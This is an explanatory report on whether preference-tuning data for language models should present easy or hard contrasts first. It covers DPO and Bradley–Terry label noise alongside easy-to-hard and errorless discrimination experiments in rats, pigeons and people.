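# Easy or Hard Contrasts First in Preference Learning, and What Discrimination Training Suggests

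## Preference pairs and what makes a contrast hard

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Each comparison is called a preference pair and consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). People supply some of these labels, and other models supply many.

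Some preference pairs contrast a helpful reply with gibberish, while others contrast two competent replies that differ in a single clause. Anyone who trains on such data has to decide whether to begin with the obvious contrasts and work towards the subtle ones, use subtle ones from the start, or drop some pairs altogether. Psychologists have long studied a similar choice in experiments that teach animals and people to tell two stimuli apart. How far their findings apply to preference learning depends on what "hard" means for a preference pair, and the word has at least three meanings.

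### From a pair to an update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of its early models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers received high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

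To learn scores from labels, one needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer, $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward, or score, of an answer. The left side is the probability that a labeller picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten points to both answers leaves the probability unchanged. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write the same model in log-odds form, where the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that $y_w$ wins. Training a reward model means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ over the pairs.

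Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the reinforcement-learning step has a known best solution. For a reward $r$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy (the model in training) takes each answer's probability under a frozen reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log of a probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one pair is then

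$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the probability ratio for an answer $y$. In it, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Write $m$ for everything inside the outer brackets. This is the implicit margin: how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. The gradient of the loss is

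$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight of the pair. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. Therefore $m = 0$, and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ for every pair in the dataset, including the gibberish pair and the single-clause pair.

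The vector in square brackets does differ at that point, in both direction and length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the ones before it. If two answers open with the same hundred tokens, the first hundred terms are equal and cancel, so only the text from the first difference onwards contributes. A pair that shares most of its text therefore tends to give a shorter vector, concentrated on where the answers diverge. The vector for an obvious pair mixes together all the ways the answers differ.

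The pairs' weights start to differ once training is under way. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and a pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. DPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, without an external curriculum. But the formula does not distinguish the model's mistakes from the labeller's, so both receive the larger weight.

### Hens, pigeons and preference pairs

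*More Than Eggs*, a study of learning in laying hens, includes a very simple discrimination experiment. A red bar and a green bar appear side by side on a screen. For each hen, one colour is the S+, the stimulus that earns a reward when chosen, and the other is the S−, which earns none. Pecking the S+ gives the hen five seconds at a trough of wheat, while pecking the S− turns the screen black and then repeats the trial. The bars change sides and orientation at random, so a hen can't pass by always pecking left. A hen passes when 80% of its choices are correct.

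The S+ corresponds to the chosen answer in a preference pair, the S− to the rejected answer, and the wheat to the label. An experimenter makes the task harder by making the two stimuli more alike. In *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, Delius, Delius and Lee (2017) used an S+ lamp that pulsed 200 times a second, which a pigeon sees as steady, and an S− lamp with a slower flicker. They raised the frequency of the S− in small steps to find the point at which the birds were right only 75% of the time. For green light, that was about 73 pulses a second. Human observers stopped seeing the flicker at about 44. A pigeon can therefore manage a choice between 200 and 60 pulses a second, but a person can't because both lamps look steady.

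The mapping is only approximate, though. A hen experiences a consequence only after it pecks, so a hen that never pecks at red never finds out what follows. In DPO the algorithm receives both answers already labeled, without the model choosing between them, and the rejected answer enters every update. A wrong peck may also have only a mild consequence. In *Tracking Changing Environments*, another experiment with birds, pecking at the S− only switched the key off, whereas the DPO gradient contains a term that lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

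The test is different too. Hens choose between two bars in front of them, which resembles a reward model's task, while a DPO-trained model has to produce an answer without being shown alternatives. Hens also see the same two colours repeatedly, and the colours differ in one controlled property. A language model sees each pair only once or a few times, and the two answers can differ in dozens of ways. The experimenter also always knows which colour is correct.

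### Three meanings of "hard"

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers disagree over whether hard pairs help or hinder preference learning. Some of that disagreement may come from different meanings of "hard".

A pair can be hard because the two answers are about equally good. Researchers estimate the quality gap from labellers' ratings or from a reward model's scores, and the estimate is only as accurate as those ratings or scores. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, call the gap in reward model scores the explicit reward margin. In one of their examples, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's own implicit rewards put the correct answer 5.5 points ahead.

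A pair can also be hard because its two answers are nearly identical, either in their text or in their internal representations. The simplest measure is edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. Shen and colleagues use a separate embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then compare the directions of the two vectors. The CHES score compares the answers' hidden states in the model being trained. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has many more similar pairs by the embedding measure than UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset.

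Closeness in text and closeness in quality do not have to go together. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measured both. Pairs made of one answer from Gemma and one from Mistral were on average 542 edits apart, with a reward margin of 0.020. Pairs made of the best and worst of five answers from Llama 2 were closer in text, at 427 edits, yet their margin was larger, at 0.028. (The selection of best and worst accounts for at least part of that margin, which rather supports the point: the way one builds the pairs sets the two quantities separately.)

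The remaining meaning is model-relative difficulty, or how hard a pair is for a particular model to rank correctly, as with the pigeons and the people. The DPO margin is zero for every pair at the start, so measuring this difficulty requires training a model first. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the "learned step" of 300 test pairs, the training step after which the implicit margin stays above 0.4. Across 40 runs, with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and different training subsets, the models learned the pairs in much the same order. For larger datasets, the researchers used validation loss as a proxy because it takes less compute.

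So the difficulty depends less on the individual model than its name implies. Deng and colleagues found something similar on UltraFeedback, where the implicit margins of a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed closely. These margins correlated only weakly with the scores of an external reward model, and some pairs with a high positive margin on one measure had a strongly negative margin on the other. A large quality gap alone therefore does not explain which pairs were easy for the small models.

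The differences are easier to see in an invented example, with the prompt "When did the First World War begin, and what set it off?" and three pairs of answers.

In the date pair, the two 300-word answers are identical except that one has 1914 and the other 1944. In the layout pair, both answers are accurate, but one is organised by date and the other by country, and raters very slightly prefer the first. In the essay pair, the chosen answer is two plain, correct sentences, and the rejected answer is a long, confident essay that blames the sinking of the Lusitania, which happened in 1915. Suppose the model already gives much more probability to 1914 than to 1944, favours accounts organised by date, and is biased towards long answers.

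| Pair | Quality gap | Shared text | For this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | large | nearly all | easy |
| Layout | **small** | little | easy |
| Essay | large | little | **hard** |

Each pair is hard in exactly one sense (for the date pair, it is the shared text). An easy-to-hard curriculum would end on the layout pair if sorted by quality gap, the date pair if sorted by shared text, and the essay pair if sorted by this model's mistakes. The last column also depends on the subject. If the prompt asked about the casualties of an obscure battle, the same one-digit edit could be very hard for the model even though the quality gap would still be large.

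### Why close quality means unreliable labels

Of the three, a small quality gap poses a special problem because the Bradley–Terry formula implies that many of the labels will be wrong. A reward gap of 3 gives $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$, so a labeller prefers the better answer about 95% of the time. A gap of 0.2 gives $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$, so about 450 out of a thousand such pairs carry the wrong label. Two independent labellers would agree on such a pair about 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and it would take about 270 labellers for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

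Real labels behave roughly like this. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, the rate expected if every pair had a gap of about 1.6. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, labellers also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta's safety reward model matched 94.3% of the labels on "significantly better" safety pairs, 65.7% on "slightly better" ones, and 55.3% where the labellers found the difference negligible or were unsure. If the pairs in that last group had a true gap of 0.2, nearly half of their labels would be wrong, and even a perfect reward model would match only 55% of them. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the model is weak or the labels are noisy.

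People are not very consistent with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one side "much better", and in 17 of the 29 pairs (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs the exact figures mean little, but the direction fits the idea that smaller differences are harder to judge consistently.

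The noise may do less harm than expected in a mixed dataset. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model differed from the noiseless label, and the trend that the theory predicts still held, with a slightly looser fit. Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random and saw little damage to reward models until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. A dataset made up entirely of pairs with a gap of 0.2 would already be beyond that range, with 45% of its labels wrong.

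The date pair does not have this problem if the labeller spots the digit. Near-identical text is not by itself a reason to expect a bad label, so an argument against "close" pairs that rests on noise applies to pairs that are close in quality rather than in wording.

Bradley–Terry is also a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways it fails. Preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Labellers can also disagree about what they want. If half of them strongly favour short answers and half strongly favour long ones, the votes split evenly, and the model fits a reward gap of zero even though no labeller was indifferent. Some labelling errors are also systematic. For example, a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and more labels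 of the same kind will not average that error away.

The difference between random and systematic error helps explain two experiments that seem to conflict. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) scored each pair with ten reward models and used the average gap between the two responses' scores as the pair's preference strength. The original labels agreed with GPT-4's judgement on 95.6% of the validation pairs with the highest strength and 54.4% of those with strength near zero. Agreement was only 16.4% for the pairs with the lowest strength, which the ten models on average ranked against their labels, so most of those labels were probably wrong. When the team flipped the labels on the weakest fifth of the training data, reward models trained on that data improved. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the 40% of pairs that were hardest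 for their model and got no improvement, so they conclude that label noise is not the main cause of the difficulty.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. Flipping a group of labels makes them more accurate only when most of them are wrong. If 55% are right, flipping leaves 45% right. The result is evidence against the idea that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled, but many of their labels could still be close to random.

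Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), says that obviously bad rejected answers may teach only coarse habits, such as when to refuse or how to format a reply, while pairs that are too similar bring noisy and expensive labels. There are three main positions on how to handle this dilemma. One is to train on easy pairs first and move to closer ones later, so that the model has already learned the right distinction when it reaches the difficult cases. Another is to use minimal contrasts from the start, because the model might mistakenly learn any other difference between the answers. The third is to leave out the closest or hardest pairs, or treat them differently in training, because they can do harm wherever they come in the order.

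## Easy before hard in animals and people

The case for starting with easy pairs has its oldest support in experiments on animals. In the 1920s, Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to tell close shades of grey apart after practising on shades that lay further apart. Pavlov saw the same with sounds and with touches on the skin, as Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017) recount in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention*. Psychologists call this the easy-to-hard effect, or transfer along a continuum. Fading is the procedure of changing the stimuli step by step from an easy contrast to the target contrast. (Herbert Terrace later used fading for another purpose, to teach pigeons with almost no errors.)

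In 1952 the psychologist Douglas Lawrence ran what became the standard test of easy-before-hard training, using rats and shades of grey. One group chose between two similar greys throughout. Another group had 30 trials on two very different shades and then switched to the similar greys. Both groups had the same total number of trials. The rats that began with the easy version were better at the similar greys in the end, although they had spent fewer trials on them. This is surprising because training on a different task rarely works better than training on the tested task itself.

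Later experimenters found the effect in other species. Pashler and Mozer (2012), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, describe a 1995 experiment by Ploog and Williams in which pigeons had to distinguish two flickering lights. The S+ stayed dark for 110 milliseconds between flashes and the S− for 88. The pigeons learned much faster if the S+ stayed dark for 1,770 milliseconds at first and the difference then shrank. Liu and colleagues (2008), in *The easy-to-hard effect in human (Homo sapiens) and rat (Rattus norvegicus) auditory identification*, trained people and rats on similar sounds. People who moved from easy to hard contrasts became more accurate than people who practised on very similar sounds throughout, and did better with new sounds. The rats improved less overall but also gained from the gradual approach.

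None of these comparisons isolates the effect of order, since the group that did better also saw a wider variety of stimuli. In *Temporal dynamics in auditory perceptual learning*, Church, Mercado and colleagues (2013) trained listeners to tell birdsongs apart by speed, and varied only the order of the contrasts across three groups. One group went from easy to hard, one went from hard to easy, and one heard the contrasts in random order. A fourth group heard only hard contrasts. Easy-to-hard training gave the best results on the critical contrast, and hard-to-easy training gave the worst. The hard-to-easy and random groups also heard easy contrasts, so easy trials alone cannot explain the gain.

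### Three explanations

One explanation is that easy contrasts draw attention to the feature that matters. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a listener who must distinguish tones of 1,000 and 1,005 hertz without knowing that they differ in pitch. The listener may spend many trials checking for differences in length or loudness. If the first tones are 1,000 and 1,300 hertz, the pitch difference is obvious, and the listener can then concentrate on pitch when the difference shrinks.

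Pashler and Mozer cite a mathematical version of this idea by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu. An ideal learner knows that the category depends on a threshold along one dimension, but doesn't know the dimension or the threshold. Examples far from the threshold rule out few possible thresholds on the right dimension, while their random values on the other dimensions gradually rule those dimensions out. A teacher should therefore start far from the threshold and move closer once the learner has found the right dimension. If there is only one dimension, the learner doesn't have to find it, so the teacher should start with two examples close to the threshold, one on each side.

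Another explanation is that the learner connects parts of each stimulus with reward or non-reward. Two similar greys activate mostly the same nerve cells, or "elements", so non-reward partly undoes what the learner has learned from reward about the shared elements. Two very different greys share few elements, so learning is fast. Some of the elements that gain strength also help to separate the similar greys, so the learner starts the hard task with some useful connections.

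The remaining explanation is that the internal representations of the stimuli change. In a neural network model by Lisa Saksida, the units in one layer compete to respond to each input. Two very similar stimuli keep activating the same units, so their representations separate slowly. Two stimuli that are easier to tell apart soon activate different units, which also separates the representations of the stimuli between them. The competition takes place without any reward or feedback.

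Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| If the cause is | Learner already knows the dimension | No feedback in the easy phase | S+ and S− swap before the hard phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | little or no gain | unclear | gain survives |
| Association | gain remains | no gain | harm at first |
| Representation | gain remains | gain remains | some gain survives |

### How association could produce the effect

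*Transfer Along a Continuum* (McLaren and Suret, 2000) describes the association account in terms of units that each respond most to one value on a dimension and less to nearby values. The following numbers are an illustration invented for this report.

Eight units stand in a line. A stimulus activates the unit at its own position with strength 1 and the immediate neighbours with strength 0.5. Each unit has a weight, which starts at 0, and the learner's output for a stimulus is the sum of each activation times its weight. The target output is +1 for the S+ and −1 for the S−. The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the unit's activation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both stimuli updated together, the change is

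$$\Delta w_i = 0.1\,\big[(1-o_+)\,a_i^{+} + (-1-o_-)\,a_i^{-}\big]$$

where $o_+$ and $o_-$ are the outputs for the S+ and the S−, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations of unit $i$ by each of them.

The hard pair is 5 (the S+) against 4 (the S−). The important measure is the hard-pair gap, the output for 5 minus the output for 4, which is 2 when learning is complete. In the first update on this pair, unit 5 gains 0.10 because the S+ activates it fully, but loses 0.05 because the S− also activates it. Unit 4 changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and the gap widens by 0.10.

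An update on an easier pair, 6 against 3, widens the hard-pair gap by 0.15. Unit 6, one of the units that separate 5 from 4, gains the full 0.10, with no loss to the S−. An update on a very easy pair, 7 against 2, widens the gap by only 0.05, because most of the learning goes to units 7, 8, 1 and 2, which neither 5 nor 4 activates.

The differences add up over ten updates:

| Schedule | Hard-pair gap |
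|---|---|
| ten on 5/4 | 0.80 |
| three on 6/3, then seven on 5/4 | 0.87 |
| three on 7/2, then seven on 5/4 | 0.69 |
| seven on 5/4, then three on 6/3 | 0.81 |

Three updates on the moderate pair improve discrimination of the hard pair as much as about four updates on the hard pair itself, whereas three on the very easy pair improve it little more than one update on the hard pair does. The order also matters, because seven updates on 5 against 4 also move the outputs for 6 and 3 apart, so the errors on that pair are smaller and the last three updates change less.

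But the moderate pair helps only for a while. If training stays on 6 against 3, the hard-pair gap levels off at 1, because the outputs for 6 and 3 reach their targets and the errors disappear. With enough further updates on 5 against 4, all four schedules would end at a gap of 2, so in this example the easy start speeds up learning but does not change the final gap. The example also gives hard-to-easy training a tiny advantage over hard pairs alone, so it does not explain why hard-to-easy training came last in the birdsong experiment.

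*Is Perceptual Learning Caused by Attentional Spotlighting or Representational Change?*, by Williams, Valdez and colleagues, tested whether easy contrasts help only by drawing attention to the relevant dimension. If so, a very easy contrast should work at least as well as a moderate one, because it makes that dimension more obvious. The contrasts were in the speed of birdsong, and each listener heard a rising song and a falling one. In the first of four blocks, one song had a very easy contrast and the other a moderate one. The remaining blocks were equally hard for both. Listeners later did better on the song that had started with the moderate contrast. This is a small piece of evidence, from a short conference abstract by students and their supervisors, without figures, but it agrees with the invented example.

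### When people already know what to look for

Pashler and Mozer ran seven experiments with students to find out when fading helps. In the first, students heard a tone and judged whether it lasted longer or shorter than half a second. One group practised on tones of 530 and 470 milliseconds throughout. The fading group began with tones of 600 and 400 milliseconds, and a computer widened the gap between the two durations by 20 milliseconds after a mistake and narrowed it by 20 after three correct answers in a row. Both groups then took a test on the 530 and 470 millisecond tones without feedback. The 68 students who finished knew from the start that only duration mattered.

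Fading made practice easier but had little effect on the test, where the fading group scored 67.8% and the other group 66.1%. In a similar experiment with line lengths, the fading group scored slightly lower. The adjustable gap often stayed wider than the one in the test, so Pashler and Mozer also tried a fixed schedule for the lines that shrank the difference in length from 52 pixels to the test's 8. The scores were 75.8% with fading and 74.9% without.

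The results were different when the students had to work out the relevant dimension themselves. They sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World" kinds. Only horn height predicted the kind, while eye size, the lightness of the head and the presence of a nose varied at random. Students who practised only on small differences in horn height scored 49.0% on the test, no better than chance, while the fading group scored 69.0%. When the difference in horn height was two and a half times as large, the first group scored 67.1% and the fading group 97.8%.

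In the sixth experiment, after six of the twelve practice blocks, everyone received a message that only horn height mattered. (Wisniewski and colleagues mistakenly describe the message as coming before training.) Performance jumped at once in both groups, and the advantage of fading in the test disappeared. The fading group scored 69.5% and the other group 75.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A single sentence could therefore replace several hundred easy trials, as one would expect if fading mainly helps people find the right dimension.

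Their last experiment fits less neatly. The demons differed in colour, and only saturation, the strength of the colour, predicted their kind. The students knew that colour mattered but not how. Fading again helped: students trained with it scored 60.9% on the test, against 51.0% for those trained without it, although the fading group's score fell from 68.2% to 57.1% over the four test blocks. In a follow-up, hue and brightness stayed fixed and only saturation varied. Students without fading still learned almost nothing, and fading still helped, so irrelevant variation in the stimuli cannot explain the gain there. The students may have been searching among several ways to describe a colour, as Pashler and Mozer suggest for the main experiment.

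Wisniewski and colleagues then looked for an effect that attention could not explain. Their participants heard short runs of rising sweeps and pressed one key for "slow" and another for "fast". The sounds lay either between 300 and 600 hertz or between 3,000 and 6,000. For each listener, the contrasts in one range started easy and became harder over four blocks, while those in the other range were hard throughout. Half the listeners had the gradual training in the low range and half in the high range. The boundary between slow and fast was the same in both ranges, and the instructions, key labels and on-screen question all directed listeners to judge speed.

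On the final test with the hardest contrast, the 20 listeners in the analysis did better in the range where training had been gradual ($p = 0.043$), even though a listener who has learned to attend to speed should be able to use that in both ranges. In a second experiment, 18 listeners trained on one day and took the test on the next. The gradual contrasts went from 5 against 8.6 octaves per second to 6.3 against 6.8. The test used a new task, choosing the faster of two sounds, and some of the sounds were shorter than any in training. Gradual training again had an advantage ($p = 0.013$).

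Attention to speed in general cannot explain a difference between two sets of sounds that the same person judges by speed. The attention account could still work if people can attend to the speed of low sounds in particular, but then "attention" means that some parts of the representation count more than others, which is very close to saying that they have larger weights.

These experiments may conflict less than they seem to with Pashler and Mozer's result for tones, where fading did not help people who knew the dimension. The 95% confidence interval for the tone experiment runs from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 6.0, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Comparing two conditions in the same person also makes small effects easier to detect, because it removes the large differences between people. The sounds also differed, and people already have plenty of experience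 judging durations and the lengths of lines. On this evidence, a large benefit comes from finding the relevant dimension, and a smaller, more specific benefit may remain after that.

### Reversals and mere exposure

If the smaller benefit comes from learned associations, swapping the S+ and the S− should turn it into a handicap. A rat that has learned to approach dark grey will approach the wrong side when only light grey brings food, but one that has learned to pay attention to brightness should still have an advantage.

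*The easy-to-hard effect* (Turney, 1976) tested this with rats and striped patterns. The easy pair was horizontal against vertical stripes, and the hard pair was stripes at 30 degrees against stripes at 60. Rats had six days on the easy pair and then ten on the hard one, while a control group had sixteen days on the hard pair. The rats did much better than the control group if the S+ of the hard pair was the pattern closer to the earlier S+. They did worse, and stayed behind for all ten days, if it was closer to the earlier S−.

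Turney also tested rats on a hard pair, stripes sloping 60 degrees to the right and 60 degrees to the left. The two patterns are equally far from horizontal and equally far from vertical, so anything the rats had learned about horizontal and vertical stripes in easy training should carry over equally to both, without helping the rats choose between them. Attention to orientation should still have helped, but the 32 rats with easy training did slightly worse than the 16 controls. Turney raises but does not rule out the possibility that the rats had instead learned to choose the steeper or the less steep pattern, which would not help when both are equally steep.

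Other results support the attention account. *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (Edmunds, Wills and Milton, 2017) cites a 1970 experiment by Mackintosh and Little in which pigeons kept the benefit of easy training after a reversal, and a later experiment that found the same in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that their results with sounds do not fit the interaction of generalised excitation and inhibition, the version of the association account supported by Turney's results with rats. Neither attention nor simple association explains all the reversal experiments, and both may contribute, to degrees that depend on the task.

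Exposure without feedback is relevant to the third explanation. McLaren and Suret took pairs of similar faces and blended one into the other in ten steps, making a series of eleven faces from each pair. In each series, faces 3 and 9 were the easy pair, and faces 5 and 7 were the hard pair. Forty students learned which key went with which face. Half began with the easy pairs and half with the hard pairs, and then all practised on the hard pairs. Those who started with the easy pairs did better in the final test.

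In a second experiment, forty other people only looked at the faces in the first phase, for two seconds each, without sorting them. Seeing the easy pairs was no longer an advantage, and people who had seen the hard pairs did slightly better, though not significantly. So the easy-to-hard effect with these faces depended on the feedback, as the association account implies. McLaren and Suret add that a model with changing representations could still fit the results if associations had a much stronger influence.

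The birdsong experiment had a different result. In one condition, people heard the songs in easy-to-hard order while they worked on an unrelated task, and they were still more accurate later. Church and colleagues point out that direct associations between sounds and responses cannot fully explain this. The two studies differ in the senses involved, the length of exposure and how the contrasts changed over time, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Still, the birdsong result makes changes in representation hard to dismiss.

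### Evidence for starting with hard examples

Easy training also has limits. Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013), in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning for Hard Compared to Easy Training*, used Glass patterns, which are fields of paired dots that seem to form a shape. Each pattern had an angle from 0 degrees (rays) to 90 degrees (rings), with spirals in between. Eight people practised on an easy contrast, 10 against 80 degrees, and another eight on a hard one, 35 against 55 degrees. Between practice blocks, both groups took tests on the hard contrast without feedback.

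After three sessions, both groups had improved, but the group with hard practice improved more. Another eight people practised on the easy contrast for six to eight sessions. On average, they stopped improving after the fifth session, still below the level of the group with hard practice. In the invented example, training only on 6 against 3 also levels off before the hard pair is fully learned.

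The group with hard practice may simply have rehearsed the test. To check this, Garcia and colleagues trained five people on a still harder contrast, 40 against 50 degrees, and tested them on 35 against 55. These five improved within each of the first two sessions, as the group with hard practice had, whereas people with easy practice improved only from one session to the next. This is only weak evidence against the rehearsal explanation because the group was so small. The larger problem for the question of curricula is that nobody in this study moved from the easy contrast to the hard one. The results show that easy practice is a poor substitute for hard practice, but not whether it is good preparation for it.

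In *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning*, Ahissar and Hochstein found that what people learned in simple visual tasks carried over to other orientations and positions when the training conditions were easy, but became more specific to the training stimuli when conditions were harder. Hard practice could therefore lead to better results than easy practice on a test that closely resembles the practice, but worse results on a test that doesn't. Hard practice does not always narrow what people can use, though. Popov and Reder (2020) had people with no knowledge of Chinese search for a target among distractors in twelve one-hour sessions. Distractors that closely resembled the target made the search harder only briefly, and training with them could benefit learning.

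Spiering and Ashby (2008) posed a more direct challenge in *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration, but Not Rule-Based Category Learning*. They compared training in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. The order made no difference when people could learn the categories with an explicit rule, but when the rule was hard to put into words, people who began with the hardest items did much better than the others.

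The stimuli were striped patches that varied in stripe width and angle. The boundary between the two categories ran diagonally, so people had to combine both properties. A simple rule such as "wide stripes are A" is right for all of the easiest items, about 80% of the intermediate ones and 60% of the hardest. Spiering and Ashby propose that people keep using this rule when they start with easy items because it works, whereas starting with hard items reveals its failure early and pushes them towards a better way of sorting.

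Edmunds and colleagues point out a problem with the final test in that experiment. Just before the test, the hard-to-easy group had practised on easy items and the easy-to-hard group on hard ones, so the most recent items could have caused the difference instead of the first ones. The second block allows a cleaner comparison because both groups sorted items of intermediate difficulty. Spiering and Ashby had also found an advantage of roughly 14 percentage points in that block for people who started with hard items.

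Edmunds and colleagues could not reproduce that advantage across four experiments with 176 students. The first directly repeated the original study's first two blocks. The second used plain lines and replaced the original tones with written feedback, because hearing a higher tone for errors and a lower one for correct answers may have confused people. The third showed each line for only 350 milliseconds to make the task harder, and its second block mixed items of all difficulties. The fourth repeated the whole original design.

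The researchers tested for the absence of an effect by calculating Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. A value below one third counts as evidence for no difference. For the second block, the four values were 0.07, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.09. People who started with easy items scored 0.9 to 3.5 points higher in all four experiments, but none of these differences was significant.

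The final test in the fourth experiment was less clear. The hard-to-easy group scored 4.9 points higher, but the Bayes factor of 0.71 is weak evidence either way. If the difference is real, it more likely came from the easy items just before the test than from the hard items at the start, because the groups scored about the same in the second block. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that the original finding was probably a false positive. Their experiments don't clearly support starting with easy items either. The failed replication also doesn't rule out the concern about simple rules, because an easy contrast can still contain a salient but irrelevant cue that overshadows the right one.

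### What the explanations would mean for a pretrained network

All of these experiments taught people or animals to distinguish stimuli. None of them involved a language model, so what follows is inference.

If attention is the main cause, how much easy pairs help a pretrained model depends on whether it already distinguishes answers along the relevant dimension. Suppose the labels reward factual accuracy, but the answers also vary in length, tone and layout. Pairs with large differences in accuracy could then help the model learn to use accuracy, as long as the other properties varied independently of the label. If supervised fine-tuning had already made accuracy the dominant distinction, the easy pairs would add little, much as fading did after the message about the horns. A clear written instruction might sometimes have the same effect as easy pairs with less effort.

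If association is the cause, what matters is how much an easy pair shares with the harder pairs that come later. For DPO this has a fairly exact form. Let $v_A$ be the difference between the log-probability gradients of the chosen and the rejected answer in pair A, and $v_B$ the same for pair B. After a small step of plain gradient descent on pair A, with learning rate $\eta$, the margin of pair B changes by approximately

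$$\Delta m_B \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_A)\;v_A \cdot v_B$$

The inner product $v_A \cdot v_B$ is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. In the invented example, the hard pair's inner product is 1 with itself, 1.5 with the moderate pair and 0.5 with the very easy pair. A pair that contrasts a helpful reply with gibberish may likewise have a long vector that has little to do with whether the war began in 1914 or 1944. Pairs with clear factual errors would more plausibly prepare a model for the date pair. One could check this before training by calculating the inner products on a sample of pairs.

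If starting with easy examples helps by changing representations, pretraining may already have made many of those changes. A pretrained language model has different internal states for many words and statements, whereas Saksida's network had to develop such differences from scratch. Easy pairs would matter most where the language model still represents two different answers in nearly the same way, and would matter less if preference tuning changed representations only slightly. Since the competition in Saksida's model needs no feedback, further training on relevant text without preference labels might bring some of the same benefit.

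## Learning with few errors by fading in the wrong alternative

The animals and students who moved from easy to hard contrasts still made mistakes. In the early 1960s, Herbert Terrace asked whether a learner needs to make mistakes at all. Lashley and Wade had argued in 1946 that an animal that has earned food with a response will keep making it to other stimuli until it has tried them and got no food.

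Terrace's task used a single key that was sometimes red and sometimes green. Pecking the key brought food when it was red (the S+) but not when it was green (the S−), so the correct response to green was to wait, and a peck at green was an error.

In *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"* (Terrace, 1963), the pigeons first learned to peck the red key. Terrace then introduced the S− as a dark key, shown for only five seconds. Over 13 steps he turned the dark key bright green, and he lengthened each presentation to three minutes. At first, the S+ and the S− differed in colour, brightness and duration. By the end they differed only in colour, and the birds had hardly ever pecked the green key.

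Terrace varied both when and how the S− first appeared. Birds made errors if they had already practiced a lot with the red key alone, or if the green key appeared at full brightness and duration from the start. They avoided errors only when the green key was introduced early and gradually.

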